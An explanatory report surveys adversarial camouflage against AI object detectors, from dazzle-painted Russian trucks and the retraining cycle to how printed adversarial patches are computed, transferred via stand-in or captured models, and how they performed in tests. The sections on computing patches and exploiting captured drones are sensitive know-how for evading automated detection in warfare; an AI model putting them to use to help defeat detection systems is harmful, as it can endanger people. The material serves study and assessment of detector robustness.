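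If that is the purpose, the orange paint, unlike the stripes, can deceive people as well as software. It also puts civilians at risk. Developers could train a detector to report orange trucks, but it would also report real road crews.

### The cycle of repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. The cycle he describes would go roughly like this:

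1. Russian crews paint trucks in a pattern that the training images don't include.
2. Ukrainian analysts notice the pattern and collect pictures of it.
3. Annotators label the pictures, and developers retrain the detector and check that it still finds plain trucks.
4. The drones receive the new model, and the pattern stops working.
5. The crews switch to another pattern.

Noticing a disguise can be slow, since misses raise no alert, but the stripes are so conspicuous that photographs of them spread within days.

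Collecting pictures probably takes longer than labelling them. Humphreys says retraining would need thousands of images. At ten seconds each, one person could label 5,000 in about 14 hours. But frames of a single truck are nearly identical, so the analysts need pictures of many trucks, from different angles and in different light. Using an editing model to add stripes to existing photographs, as TNO did with foliage and nets, might save time.

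Ukraine has an advantage in the next step because it can copy one retrained model to every drone, while Russia has to paint each truck. Suppose Russia has 1,000 trucks and paints 50 a day, and the stripes work perfectly until the new model arrives. If the model arrives 20 days after the first truck is painted, that truck gets 20 days of protection and the last one gets none, for an average of about 10 days. If it arrives after 10 days, only half the trucks have been painted, and the fleet average is about 2.5 days. In this example, halving the retraining time cuts the average protection to a quarter. The numbers are invented, and neither side has published real ones.

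Newdick notes that developers could retrain a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A striped truck would then be easier to find than a plain one. The Russians would have trouble telling when developers had done this, because a truck that arrives safely may have deceived a drone or may never have met one. Brave1's refusal to give details adds to their uncertainty.

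It is less clear whether each new pattern would work as well as the last. Moore worried that programmers could spend a lot of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next appeared. But a detector trained on many patterns might learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. Training on TNO's crude black bars, which looked like no real camouflage, still recovered about a fifth of the lost score. If other unrelated patterns help in the same way, each repainting would be less effective than the one before.

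Training against disguises can also cause false alarms. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted in the Modern Ghana article, warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar patterns, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Developers would then have to choose between missing some striped trucks and endangering civilians.

Decoys go through a similar cycle. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, suggests a new decoy may benefit from a "window of first exposure", which closes once developers have trained the system on confirmed examples. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he says its effect on automated classifiers is unproven.

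People can change their appearance much faster than trucks can. A soldier can crawl, roll or pick up a box, then try something else a minute later. Developers can't retrain a detector that quickly, so they would have to train it on a wide range of postures and coverings before deployment.

### Human observers and thermal cameras

A truck with white dazzle stripes stands out to people far more than a dark green one, so Newdick thinks such paint is only useful where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. According to the Economist article, human operators still fly most combat drones remotely, and the markings are unlikely to fool them.

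However, a human who authorises strikes may be supervising several drones and looking only at what their software has flagged. The paint could therefore still help against such a system, though it is a poor defence against a pilot watching live video.

Thermal cameras are the other difficulty, because paint does little to change the heat a truck gives off. Marijan says dazzle would offer very little protection if the drones rely mainly on thermal imaging. Defense Express adds that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. The stripes might still show faintly on a sunny day, because white paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green and could stay slightly cooler, but a hot engine would usually be much more visible.

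Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, says the result will depend on how the drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both kinds of camera, but no public source says which one their recognition software relies on to find trucks.

The thermal objection is weaker for the Marines' cardboard box, because cardboard blocks most body heat and a thermal camera would mainly record the temperature of the box. Somersaulting would hide no heat, so a detector that used thermal images would miss the Marine only if his shape or movement was unfamiliar in those images too.

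## How a printed adversarial pattern is computed

Someone with access to a detector can run a program that repeatedly changes a design to lower the detector's scores. Researchers call the result an adversarial pattern, or a patch if it covers only one area, such as a square of cardboard or the front of a shirt.

### How small changes add up

A toy model shows why such a design can exist. Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by that pixel's fixed weight, either +0.01 or −0.01. It adds the results and converts the sum to a score with the formula used earlier for the rock and the person on sand. When a person is in view, the sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.62.

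Now someone darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel lowers the sum by only 0.0001, but an image of 10,000 pixels lowers it by a lot:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The sum falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the score falls from 0.62 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer reports the person, although few people would notice a 1 per cent change in brightness.

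Fewer pixels can have the same effect if each changes more:

400 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 1.0

A patch changes a small area of the image strongly and leaves the rest alone. A human can see it, but that may not matter to someone who only has to fool software. With the 1,920-pixel camera described earlier, a 40-centimetre square held up at 30 metres covers nearly 500 pixels. At 300 metres it covers about five, which leaves hardly any room for a design.

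The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If all 10,000 pixels moved up or down by 0.01 at random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically shift by about 0.01 instead of 1.0. Camera noise therefore does far less harm than a computed pattern of the same strength.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a program that really was a weighted sum of pixels. The program distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of its range, whichever did more to mislead the program, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

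A real detector is more complicated, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But for any image, a program can calculate whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the score. This is the same kind of calculation as in training, except that the program adjusts the pattern's pixels and keeps the detector's parameters fixed.

The pattern doesn't always have to be on the person. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that could sit anywhere in an image and make the detector miss every object in it. In the toy model, this works because every pixel contributes to the sum. In a real network, the later layers combine information from large parts of the image, so a strong signal in one corner can affect boxes elsewhere.

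### What the program minimises

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, published the best-known method for hiding people. Their target was YOLOv2, a popular detector, and their pattern was a printed square about 40 centimetres wide that a person held in front of their body. The program looked for the pattern with the lowest total of three quantities:

total = highest object score + α × unprintable colours + β × abrupt pixel changes

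In the paper's symbols:

L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv

The weights α and β set how much the two penalties count. The object score, which the program averages over many images, is the part that hides the person.

The program minimises the highest score because a detector usually places several overlapping boxes on one person. If these score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a pattern that lowers only the 0.62 still leaves the person detected. Minimising the highest score makes the program work on whichever box currently scores highest.

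YOLOv2 gives each box an object score, estimating how likely it is to contain an object, and a separate score for each class. Thys and colleagues separately tried minimising the person score, the object score and their product. Lowering the person score tended to make the detector report some other class. One pattern that lowered the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and "teddy bear" seemed to outweigh "person" in the detector's output. Such a pattern would be less useful against a detector that has no teddy bear class. Lowering the object score alone worked best, cutting recall to 26 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a patch of random noise.

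Averaging over many images is necessary because people differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, and may face the camera or turn away. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked the detection of stop signs, which are nearly always red octagons at the side of a street. A pattern computed on a single photograph of a person might depend on that person's coat or the wall behind them. The team therefore placed the same pattern on many photographed pedestrians and kept changes that lowered the scores across the whole collection.

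### Allowing for the printer and the camera

A pattern that works on a screen may fail on paper, because the camera never records exactly the pixels the program computed. The person tilts the board, the light changes, and the camera adds blur and noise. In the toy model, tilting the pattern moves its dark and bright spots onto pixels with different weights, so some of the spots raise the score.

To address this, the program simulates these changes during the search. Each time it places the pattern on a photograph, it first rotates and resizes the pattern at random, varies its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then minimises the average score over these versions. The table shows two hypothetical patterns on the person who scores 0.62 without a pattern.

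| Pattern | Score, seen straight on | Score, seen tilted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A program that considered only the straight view would choose A, which stops working when the person tilts it. Averaging the two views favours B, whose best result is weaker than A's but which keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 in both. Like training data, the simulation covers only the changes that somebody thought to include. A pattern computed without simulated rain or a steep downward view may fail in those conditions.

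The two penalties deal with other differences between screen and paper. A screen can show some vivid colours that ink cannot reproduce. If the pattern uses them, the printer substitutes other colours, which changes the pixel values the design depends on. The penalty for unprintable colours adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest one a printer can produce.

The penalty for abrupt changes is larger when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Without it, the program tends to produce something like coloured static. A distant camera would blend the tiny dots together and record a fine black-and-white pattern as plain grey. It would capture smooth patches of colour more accurately. Both penalties rule out some designs that would work well on a screen in favour of designs that are more likely to work in print.

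### Folding cloth and less conspicuous designs

Cardboard stays flat, so turning or tilting it moves every part of the pattern according to one simple rule. A shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks, and each fold stretches, squeezes or hides a different part. Rotating and resizing the whole pattern doesn't reproduce these changes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added a model of how cloth folds. They filmed people wearing a shirt with a printed checkerboard and tracked how its corners moved from frame to frame. They then used a standard formula for bending thin sheets to estimate how the points in between had moved. The program applied these distortions to the pattern during the search, so that the final design had to work on creased cloth. When the team printed the older cardboard pattern on a shirt, the wearer evaded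 detection only 18 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent with the team's own pattern.

They also dropped the penalty for unprintable colours, because it was hard to decide how much weight to give it. Instead, they measured how printing and filming changed colours, and had the program apply the same change to every candidate design so that it could evaluate each one in the colours a camera would record.

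Patterns computed this way are usually garish, so people can easily spot them, and developers who obtain pictures of a well-known pattern can train a detector to find it. Later researchers therefore looked for designs that could pass as ordinary clothing. One approach uses a generative model to draw every candidate, which limits the search to things such as flowers or animals. The best design from this restricted set can't be more effective than the best from the full set, and it will usually be less effective. A flowery shirt might attract little attention on a city street, but it would still stand out on a soldier.

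### What the adversary must know about the detector

Thys and colleagues had YOLOv2 on their own computer, so they could use its internal parameters to calculate how each pixel affected its scores. Researchers call this white-box access, and they call an attack made without those parameters a black-box attack.

Some black-box attackers can still submit images to the detector and see its output. They can change a pattern slightly, check whether the score falls, and keep the change if it does. This is slow because a patch of 400 pixels has 1,200 colour values, so testing each one separately takes 1,200 queries per round of adjustments. An attacker might be able to send that many queries to an online service, but normally can't query an enemy's drone at all.

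An adversary with no access to the real detector has to compute the pattern on a stand-in, such as a public detector, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

Suppose a second detector in the toy model also has weights of +0.01 and −0.01, and they match the first detector's weights at 75 per cent of the pixels. A pattern that lowers the first detector's sum by 1.0 lowers the second's by only 0.5, because it raises the second's sum at the pixels where the weights differ. If only half the weights match, the effects cancel out and the pattern does not transfer.

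Detectors that learned from similar images may well resemble each other in this way, because the same cues lowered their loss during training. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep network, then showed them to a much simpler model trained for the same task. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time, which would be unlikely if their flaws were unrelated.

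This matters for militaries because anyone can train a stand-in detector on the kind of public datasets that TNO's vehicle detectors started from. It is uncertain how much of the shared weakness remains after further training on secret images. A detector for thermal video would probably share fewer weaknesses with a stand-in trained on colour photographs.

Transfer is also unreliable between detectors that are built differently. Thys and colleagues report that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Xu and colleagues found that transfer drops further once a pattern is printed, so they computed one pattern against two detectors at once, giving more weight to whichever it currently fooled least. This helps against those two detectors, but the pattern may still fail against others.

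A captured system could remove much of the uncertainty. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link must store its detector's parameters on board. If engineers recover a crashed drone and can read its memory, they have white-box access. If the memory is encrypted, they may still be able to show pictures to the drone's camera and watch whether it locks on. This is a slow form of black-box access. They could also learn which sensor the drone uses, how far it shrinks each frame, which classes it recognises and perhaps its detection threshold.

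When a whole fleet runs the same retrained model, each capture is more valuable because one drone exposes the model in all the others. This information goes out of date at the next retraining, when a pattern computed on the captured model has to transfer to the new version. It probably would to some extent if the developers had added only a few images, and less if they had changed the network itself.

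### Near-linear behaviour

Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why these patterns exist. The disagreement matters in practice because the explanations differ on whether more training images would solve the problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from programs that classify whole images and from faint changes spread over every pixel, so applying it to printed patches involves some guesswork.

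Goodfellow and colleagues think that real networks behave much like the toy model. Developers build networks from parts that act almost like weighted sums, because such networks are easier to train. Many small changes in the right direction therefore add up. This would also explain why one pattern can work on many different images, since the effect depends on the direction of the changes rather than the exact starting point.

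If the weakness comes from the network being too linear, training it on more ordinary images would do little good, because the extra data would only determine its weights more precisely. Developers would need to build a less linear network or train the existing one on altered images.

Later work has cast doubt on this linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) changed images step by step and found that networks responded less linearly in the harmful directions than in random ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that truly linear models don't always have the weakness. Small effects may still add up in a network that is far from linear, but in that case the toy model illustrates the problem without fully explaining it.

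### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network has learned real features of the images that people cannot see. For instance, woven cloth might leave a faint texture in the pixels that helps to separate people from rocks. No human would look for this texture, but the network learns to use it because doing so lowers the loss. A pattern can then cancel the texture without changing anything a human would notice.

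Let *y* be +1 for a person and −1 for anything else, and let *f(x)* measure some feature of image *x*. In their definition, the feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f(x)* is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose the cloth texture has an average of 0.3 and the adversary can lower it by 0.5. The average falls to −0.2, so the texture now indicates the wrong answer. A human outline with an average of 0.8 that the adversary can lower by only 0.1 still has an average of 0.7, so it is robust.

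To test the idea, the team used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new classes at random, so the labels looked wrong to a human. Then they trained a new network on these images alone. It classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that also applies to real cats.

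On this account, more images of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the texture would be just as predictive in a million photographs as in a thousand, and the network would learn it even better. The account also explains transfer, since different networks would find the same features in similar data. The team trained five kinds of network on such altered images, and the kinds that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's altered images.

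Hidden features can't explain every adversarial image, however. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed altered images that fooled one network but not others, and taught a new network nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, conclude that some adversarial images exploit hidden features and others don't. They altered images to fool one network and checked how much the same changes affected four others, which had the same design but different random starting parameters. When each pixel could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40 per cent of the successful changes barely affected the other networks. At 8 steps, that share fell to 0.2 per cent.

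Weak changes, then, often exploit a quirk of one network, while stronger ones mostly exploit something the networks have in common. A printed patch may still transfer poorly, even though it changes its pixels by far more than 8 steps. Transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN was poor, and the networks in each of Crawford's comparisons all had the same design, whereas an adversary's stand-in may differ in design from the real detector.

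### Gaps in the training data

A third explanation is that networks have seen too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in which two classes form overlapping clouds of points. A single training example was enough to label 99 per cent of new points correctly. Labelling points correctly after small, deliberate changes to every coordinate took far more examples, and the number grew roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. If each coordinate were a pixel, going from 10,000 pixels to a million would require about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method could avoid this increase.

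This explanation gives the most reason to expect that more data would help, but the amount needed depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, where every value was either +1 or −1, rounding each altered value back to +1 or −1 removed the need for extra examples. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also reports that the amount needed depends on the data. Photographs are harder. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained on attacked versions of 300 million synthetic pictures and still reached only 74 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

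Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that, for one artificial dataset, a model's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest error. When the data has many dimensions, even a very accurate model has errors close to typical inputs. More training data would then help only as far as it reduced the model's ordinary error rate. If real images behave in the same way, a detector that misses one person in five is far from secure against small changes to its input images.

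### Too many features for the network

Gorton and Lewis favour a newer explanation called superposition. A network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an adversary can activate many unrelated features a little, so that their combined interference outweighs the feature that matters. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy model, with hidden features in place of pixels.

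In small artificial networks, researchers found that more overlap between features made the network easier to fool, and that training it to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect and had to estimate the overlap indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why a pattern computed against one model can also fool another. If superposition is the main cause, the network lacks room to represent features separately, and more training images would not obviously help.

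Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked at the effect of data directly by comparing 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test pictures with masks, noise, changes of artistic style and similar effects, and fitted a formula to the share of correct answers that became wrong:

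attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, increasing the number of training images about 18,000-fold, from the smallest set to the largest, lowers the rate from 36 to 23 per cent. This may overstate the benefit of data, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. None of the alterations was computed to exploit these models' weaknesses, so the formula describes resistance to unfamiliar appearance better than resistance to a pattern that a program has fitted to one detector.

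## What tests of printed patterns have found

In published tests, people wearing or carrying a computed pattern have escaped detection in none to all of the video frames. Most of the high figures come from tests with the camera a few metres away and with the same detector that researchers had used to compute the pattern. Results also depend on whether the researchers printed the pattern or only added it to existing images. Fooling a detector is much easier with a digitally added pattern, because printing, folds and changes of light can't spoil it.

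### Tests on people

Xu and colleagues ran the best-known early test with their printed T-shirt. They filmed 24 videos on a phone of two or three people walking about, one of them wearing the shirt. Against YOLOv2, the wearer escaped detection in 64 per cent of frames indoors and 47 per cent outdoors. In videos with people and places that the team hadn't used to compute the pattern, the figure was 59 per cent. Faster R-CNN detected the wearer more often, missing them in 50 per cent of frames indoors, 42 per cent outdoors and 48 per cent with new people and places.

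A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a companion in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where it missed everyone. However, the team set the confidence threshold at 0.7, which favoured the wearer. The person standing in the open in the invented drone frame scored 0.62, so the software would have missed them at that threshold even without a pattern.

*DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern designed to resemble a picture of a dog so that people would not find it suspicious. It reports a success rate of 82 per cent "in the digital world" and 65 per cent in the physical world. These figures come from different detectors and different calculations, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of printing.

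For the 82 per cent, the team added the pattern to photographs of pedestrians, ran YOLOv7 on them and subtracted the resulting mAP from 100:

100 − 17.7 = 82.3

Missed people, false alarms and badly placed boxes all lower mAP, so YOLOv7 did not necessarily miss 82 per cent of the people. The 65 per cent figure comes from footage of one man, about three metres from the camera, wearing the pattern printed on a T-shirt. The detector was YOLOv3-tiny, a small model for cameras with little computing power. The same pattern had reached 93 per cent against that detector in photographs.

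The paper's main text doesn't show how the 65 per cent follows from its frame counts, and its definitions are hard to reconcile with its table. On one reading of the table, the detector also missed the man in about 40 per cent of the frames in which his hand covered the pattern. If so, something other than the pattern caused many of the misses.

The highest figures for printed patterns come from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*. They noticed that older patterns often failed when something covered a small part of them, so they computed one whose parts also work separately. Three people wore it as a chest poster and as shirts and a dress with the pattern repeated all over, and the team took 108 frames for each condition. Against YOLOv2, the posters succeeded in 80 per cent of frames overall and the clothes in 91 per cent. At distances of 1.5 and 3 metres, the clothes succeeded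 in every frame.

The team counted a frame as a success if the detector reported nobody or if it drew a "person" box that overlapped the real person by less than 0.5. They acknowledge that misplaced boxes sometimes appeared. Such a box could still lead an operator to look at the right part of the screen.

Cheng and colleagues tried older patterns under the same conditions. Xu's pattern, printed as a poster, worked in 32 per cent of frames, compared with 57 per cent on a T-shirt in Xu's own tests. The original cardboard pattern from Thys and colleagues worked in 13 per cent. Cheng's team copied Xu's pattern from the published paper, which may have weakened it. Researchers also have more reason to make their own pattern perform well than a rival's, so neither comparison is entirely neutral.

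### Clothing for thermal cameras

Ink barely changes the heat a surface gives off, so printed patterns mostly disappear in a thermal image. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing that uses insulating material instead. Its wearers escaped detection by YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv2, in 80 per cent of frames indoors and 77 per cent outdoors.

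Unlike many such studies, this one gives figures for other clothes too. Indoors, the detector missed people in ordinary clothing in 7 per cent of frames and people in clothing with a random thermal pattern in 27 per cent. The random pattern therefore produced about a quarter of the increase in misses:

(26.5 − 7.1) / (80.1 − 7.1) = 0.27

That part of the effect did not require computing a pattern to fool the detector. It probably comes from hiding some of the wearer's heat and making the rest look unfamiliar.

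A system with both an ordinary and a thermal camera is harder to deceive, because a pattern that works in one image may leave the person visible in the other. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothes with separate patterns for the two cameras, using 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images from 116 videos of volunteers in groups of two to four. The paper reports that the clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two kinds of image in different ways. Adding a thermal camera therefore does not fully protect against these patterns, at least when their makers have access to the combined detector.

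The table compares the main tests on people. Every rate in it is for the detector that the researchers used to compute the pattern.

| Test | Form | Detector | Setting | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Printed T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Indoors / outdoors / new people and places | Wearer missed, companion found, threshold 0.7 | 64% / 47% / 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | Printed T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | Indoors / outdoors / new people and places | Same | 50% / 42% / 48% |
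| Guesmi and colleagues | Added to images | YOLOv7 | Photographs of pedestrians | 100 minus mAP | 82% |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Printed T-shirt | YOLOv3-tiny | One man, about 3 m | Not fully explained | 65% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Printed poster | YOLOv2 | 1.5 m / 3 m / 4.5 m / outdoors | Score or overlap below 0.5 | 70% / 90% / 83% / 57% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Printed clothes | YOLOv2 | 1.5 m / 3 m / 4.5 m / outdoors | Same | 100% / 100% / 86% / 69% |
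| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | Insulating clothes | YOLOv9 | Indoors / outdoors | Wearer missed | 80% / 77% |

### From screen to paper

Researchers can measure the effect of printing only by testing the same pattern on the same detector in both digital and printed form. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) did this with five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. They computed patterns with two published methods, one against YOLOv3 and the other against Faster R-CNN, and printed them as stickers.

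Without a pattern, the detectors gave the objects an average confidence score of 0.97. Adding the pattern digitally lowered the average to 0.66, but printing the same pattern lowered it only to 0.90. Two of the ten scores fell below a threshold of 0.5 with the digital patterns, but none did with the printed ones, where the lowest score was 0.58, for the cup.

The team used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and placed the camera only half a metre away, but more than 99 per cent of a pattern's pixels changed in value between the digital version and the photographed sticker. Even between photographs that the team took 30 seconds apart under constant laboratory conditions, 78 per cent of the pixels differed.

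These results probably overstate how much the best patterns lose when printed. Biton's team used the default settings of a public software library, whereas Xu's team measured how printing changed colours and corrected for it in advance. The success rate of Xu's pattern fell less, from 74 per cent on digitally altered video to 57 per cent on cloth. Biton's team was also promoting an alternative method, which computes the pattern while a projector displays it on the real object, so a large loss from printing supported their case.

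### Vehicles at long range

In the published test with the most military images, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf added a faint pattern digitally to entire video frames rather than printing one. Their 2024 TNO study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used footage from a public American collection that shows nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, driving in circles. The collection covers distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the study used those up to 4,500.

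They trained YOLOv3 on this footage and computed the pattern with full access to the detector. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, a difference most people would not notice. On daytime infrared video, recall fell from 70 per cent to 4 per cent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the pattern's design caused the drop.

The abstract says that a pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered mAP at the other distances by a median of more than 95 per cent, but the paper's own figures show reductions of between 78 and 100 per cent, with a median of about 90. The 100 per cent reduction was at 4,500 metres, where the detector's mAP was only 10 before the attack, so it fell by just 10 points.

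The abstract contains the same claim about vehicle types, and here the daytime infrared figures support it. A pattern computed on an infantry fighting vehicle and a sport utility vehicle lowered mAP on the other seven types by a median of 97 per cent. The effect was weaker at night, with an average reduction of 87 per cent, and in visible light, at 75 per cent.

These figures are very weak evidence about vehicles with painted or printed patterns. To use one of the tested patterns, an adversary would have to alter the images inside the enemy's system, for example by tampering with the camera or its video stream. The researchers consider this unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, though they think the damage could be severe. Someone with that much access might also have simpler options, such as freezing the video.

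The digital pattern also covered all 640,000 pixels of the frame that the detector received, whether the vehicle was 1,000 or 4,500 metres away. A printed square takes up less of the frame as distance increases.

### A Jeep seen from above

Printed patterns failed completely in the test that came closest to a drone's view. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested them on a Jeep in the Californian desert. The researchers, most of whom worked at RAND, an American research organisation, fixed a printed square about 1.2 metres wide to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres up. The team ran four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

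The patterns had worked well when the team added them to images digitally. The larger pattern cut one detector's mAP on aerial pictures of cars from 45 to zero. A same-sized square of random colours lowered it to 27, so blocking the view accounted for part of the loss. The patterns also worked moderately well in close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets, which suggests that printing alone had not ruined them.

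The researchers think that scale was the main reason. One pattern was 160 pixels wide, and they had computed it on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the pattern would be 48 metres wide:

160 × 0.3 m = 48 m

The printed version was about a fortieth of that width. In a digital example, shrinking the pattern by only a tenth removed its effect.

This was a weak attack, so its failure is only moderate evidence against printed patterns in general. The team didn't simulate tilting or changes of light when computing the patterns, and simulated changes of size for only one, which did no better than the rest. Their method was also better suited to making the detector draw many false boxes than to hiding a vehicle. For a detector trained on drone pictures of a military vehicle, the larger pattern cut mAP from 71 to 2 but average recall only from 77 to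 73, so the detector was still finding most of the vehicles among the false alarms.

The detectors were also weak. The one trained on satellite images had an mAP of 5, compared with 28 for the winner of a public competition on the same data. The researchers conclude that such patterns were not a major threat in the situation they studied, but say a different attack might have worked.

### Distance and pixels

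Most published success rates for printed patterns on people cover distances of only a few metres. Xu's shirt worked well up to 4 metres, but beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The thermal clothing quickly became less effective beyond 8 metres. In Cheng's tests, the cardboard pattern from Thys and colleagues worked in 59 per cent of frames at 3 metres but in none at 4.5 metres.

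The number of pixels on the pattern matters more than the distance in metres, so these distances don't carry over directly to a military camera. Xu's team shrank each frame to 416 by 416 pixels. If their phone had a 60-degree field of view, a pattern 40 centimetres wide would have been about 21 pixels across at 7 metres. The 1,920-pixel camera in the earlier examples, with the same field of view, would show the pattern at that size from about 32 metres. A zoom lens that narrowed the view to 6 degrees would increase that distance to roughly 350 metres, ignoring haze and camera shake.

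A zoom lens could make a pattern effective at long range, but it would also help the detector to find people who aren't wearing one. When the pattern is 21 pixels wide in the image, an adult is nearly 90 pixels tall, and a detector can often recognise people who appear much smaller than that. A wearer walking towards a camera probably has to pass through a zone in which the detector can recognise the body but the pattern is too coarse to work.

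Patterns are also less effective when they are smaller relative to the person. Guesmi's team varied the size digitally in tests against YOLOv3-tiny. The detector's mAP was 7 when the pattern was 0.6 times the size of the box around the person, 15 at 0.5 times, 37 at 0.4 and 59 at 0.3. Patterned clothing that covers the whole body therefore has an advantage over a square on the chest.

### Angle, folds and light

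A flat pattern looks narrower to a camera as it turns away. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) measured how this weakens patterns in simulation, adding them digitally to pictures and testing them on a program that classifies whole images. The patterns lost most of their effect at about 60 degrees, where a flat square appears half as wide as it is, and nearly all of it by 70 degrees. Computing the patterns over a wider range of angles helped but did not remove this limit.

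Xu's shirt was more sensitive to viewing angle, and its success rate fell sharply at just 30 degrees. Viewing a person from steeply above has the same effect as the person turning away. If a drone's camera points 60 degrees below the horizontal, its view of the chest is 60 degrees away from straight-on, even when the person is standing upright and facing the drone. From directly overhead, the chest is hidden.

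Covering the whole garment with the pattern solves much of the problem for a camera at ground level. Cheng's clothes worked in 96 per cent of frames taken from all sides of the wearer. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a similar test of printed shirts and trousers, using frames taken at even intervals from video of two people turning in circles. This is more informative than testing with the wearer facing the camera, but the camera stays at one height, so the test doesn't reproduce the view from above.

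Folds can weaken a pattern just as much. Guesmi's team digitally creased a competing pattern that resembled a natural picture, and its success rate against YOLOv3-tiny dropped from 90 per cent to 31 per cent. Their own pattern, which they had designed using simulated creases, lost only 9 percentage points. Posture matters for the same reason. The wearer of Xu's shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 63 per cent of frames while running on the spot, 53 per cent while crouching and 32 per cent while sitting.

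Soldiers often carry a rifle, a radio or ammunition pouches in front of their chest. No test in the table included such equipment, but Cheng's team asked people to cover part of the poster with their hands. With one hand on it, the older pattern, from Thys and colleagues, worked in 2 per cent of frames and Cheng's in 96 per cent. With both hands, the older pattern never worked and Cheng's worked in 81 per cent. Equipment might therefore defeat an older pattern but not necessarily a newer one.

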